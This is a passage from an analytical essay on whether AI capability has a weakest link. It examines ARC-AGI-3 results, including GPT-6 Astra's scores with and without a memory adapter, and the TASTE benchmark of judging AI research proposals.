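A strict weakest-link rule would be no better as a general measure. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give GPT-5 a zero because of its memory storage score, although many people found it useful for work that fits into one conversation. A model doesn't need memory storage to answer a single question, but it does for a job that lasts months. So it makes little sense to ask for a model's weakest link without specifying the task.

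Hendrycks and colleagues also describe ways strengths already compensate for weaknesses. Developers put whole codebases into a model's prompt to make up for poor memory storage, and connect the model to search tools to make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are inefficient and that long prompts will fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, weak memory will limit long jobs much more than short ones. But they did not measure how job performance depends on the weakest score, so their table doesn't test the engine analogy.

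### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a better test because scores rose quickly and the same model took it with two kinds of memory. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting, and they score higher for solving the games in fewer actions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, every leading model the foundation tested scored below 1%, although people could solve every game. R&D World gives the best score as 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

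In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in November, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

This looks like the jump that the weakest-link argument predicts, but the overall scores alone can't show whether one ability improved or all of them did. ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change" and lists four abilities that the games require: exploring, building a model of the environment, setting goals, and planning and carrying out actions. Perhaps the earlier models were already good at three of these and Astra supplied the fourth. Suppose, as a simplification of the real scoring, that the total score is the product of four success rates. The total would rise from 0.5% to about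 63% if three rates stayed at 95% and the fourth rose from 0.6% to 73%. It would rise by about the same amount if all four rates rose from 27% to 89%.

The list of abilities isn't fixed either. Before the launch, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, said that the new benchmark would require exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment. The later list drops memory and alignment and adds building a model of the environment. Both lists reasonably describe the same kind of game, so a developer looking for the missing skill would find different candidates in each.

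Once a leading model learned how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. In one setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that AI might learn to solve the games but need many more actions than people. That prediction assumed that solving the games and solving them efficiently were separable abilities, but the models mostly showed both together.

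#### The same model with a different memory

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two ways. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With a "provider adapter", the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. The table shows the scores at each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before acting.

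| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At low reasoning effort, the adapter raised the score by 80 points. The model was the same in both setups, so this is a clear example of a detachable piece causing a jump. The adapter also changed how much reasoning effort mattered. Changing the effort could move the score by 45 points without the adapter, but even a model with no extra reasoning scored nearly 97% with it.

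A likely explanation is that Astra could work out the games but often lost track of what it had already worked out. On games it solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, as one would expect if it no longer had to redo earlier reasoning. This fits the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that memory is a bottleneck. But the adapter is the kind of workaround they distrust, and it removed almost all of the shortfall. These games are short and self-contained, so the result doesn't show that the adapter would be enough for a job lasting weeks.

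ARC Prize says that the standard setup provides all the information a player needs and leaves the model to decide what to write down, so the adapter did not supply something entirely absent. One could therefore describe the shortfall as a missing memory component or as poor note-taking. Engineers can fix it by adding the adapter, but better training might fix it in the model itself. GPT-6.2 Astra's higher score on the standard setup might reflect better notes, better play or both.

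The adapter doesn't explain the rise since March, because Astra's 62.7% came from the standard setup. ARC Prize highlights Astra's unusually dense and precise notes, in which the model invented a kind of algebra to record the positions of objects and plan several moves ahead. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, welcomed this as evidence that Astra can build symbolic models of the world. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he also complained that little is known about how the system works. Because the notes are part of Astra's output, they show that it can use symbols in this way but don't establish that it has a separate mechanism for doing so.

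### TASTE

While scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose, scores on a test of research judgement did not. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in answer to questions such as why a defence that does well on benchmarks keeps failing in use. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

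Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The rest were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of agents. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the benchmark with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

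Taken at face value, these results support one assumption behind the weakest-link argument. Models can improve enormously at unfamiliar games and remain poor at judging research, so scores for the two abilities are at least partly separable. But the research-judging benchmark is too small to rule out moderate progress. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the difference between two models' scores has a margin of roughly 14 points if their errors are unrelated. A newer model could be several points better and still score lower by chance.

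The same uncertainty applies to Fable 5's lead, because the best of nearly twenty models guessing independently could easily score around 60%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing, since its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and extra effort helped similarly when it rated proposals one at a time. No other model improved with effort in both formats.

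#### A missing skill or a misleading habit

Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. In some pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and the models often focused on how well each one answered it, although Baig and colleagues had told them not to. The models' written justifications suggested that the question drove 42% of their choices for these pairs, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions. Hiding the question improved accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 of them.

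Fable 5 was right about 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same setup as its overall score of 60%, it must have been right about only four of the other 18, when guessing would get about nine. So at least part of its low score seems to come from sticking closely to the user's question, a habit that is useful elsewhere, rather than from missing judgement. GPT-6.2 Astra's below-chance score could have the same cause, or it could be bad luck.

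The problem here is an existing habit that may be getting in the way, rather than a missing skill, as with the attention heads whose removal improved SmolLM3's arithmetic. A developer might gain more by weakening that habit in the right situations than by teaching research judgement from scratch.

The human ratings also limit what we can conclude from a low score. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, and others from different expectations about what would work or different views of what mattered. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the raters nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Filtering the pairs raised agreement to 77%, but the resulting test is based on the confident preferences of a few people.

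#### Whether taste is one ability

Other tests of research taste give different results. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score on *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of taste in experimental research. He suspects the benchmark may really measure experimental design, and that leaked answers may have inflated the score. Even so, the same model came first on one test of "taste" and scored below chance on another, so the word probably covers several abilities.

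*IdeaTaste* (2026) locates the weakness more narrowly, concluding that the main bottleneck is turning a direction into a specific plan. It compares more than 90,000 proposals by six language models with the papers that researchers published in the following year. The models chose tasks and methods similar to those of human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. TASTE tests a separate step, the judgement of finished plans. A company that tried to supply the missing skill of "research taste" would first have to decide whether it meant making specific plans or judging finished ones.

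Poor judgement of proposals would also do less damage than the fifth step in the earlier example. A model that chooses at random between two proposals still picks the better one half the time, and the research continues either way. A person could also make the choice and leave the rest to the model, as AI Impacts suggests in its reply to the weakest-link argument. This would slow a fully automated research programme but not reduce its output to almost nothing. Mowshowitz doubts that research taste will be a limiting factor when AI systems do AI research.

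### What the two records leave open

The models in these comparisons differ in many ways at once, including their training data and probably their size. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 could come from a new mechanism for understanding games or from an improvement in something that most tasks use. The flat scores on TASTE could mean that the models lack judgement, that other habits override it, or that the test has too few pairs to detect progress. The published scores fit all of these explanations, even though each describes a different network.

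Similar scores don't imply similar networks either, as the two skull networks showed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a team called Tufa Labs won the ARC Prize's separate competition for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored close to that on the standard setup, with 70.3%, but the team's open-source system, which can run offline, may work quite differently.

A researcher could test whether playing the games and judging research are separable in training by training a copy of Astra on research proposals alone and seeing whether its game scores change. They could test whether the two are separable in parts by disabling the neurons that matter most for the games and retesting the model's judgement of research. Both experiments require the model's weights, which OpenAI has not released.
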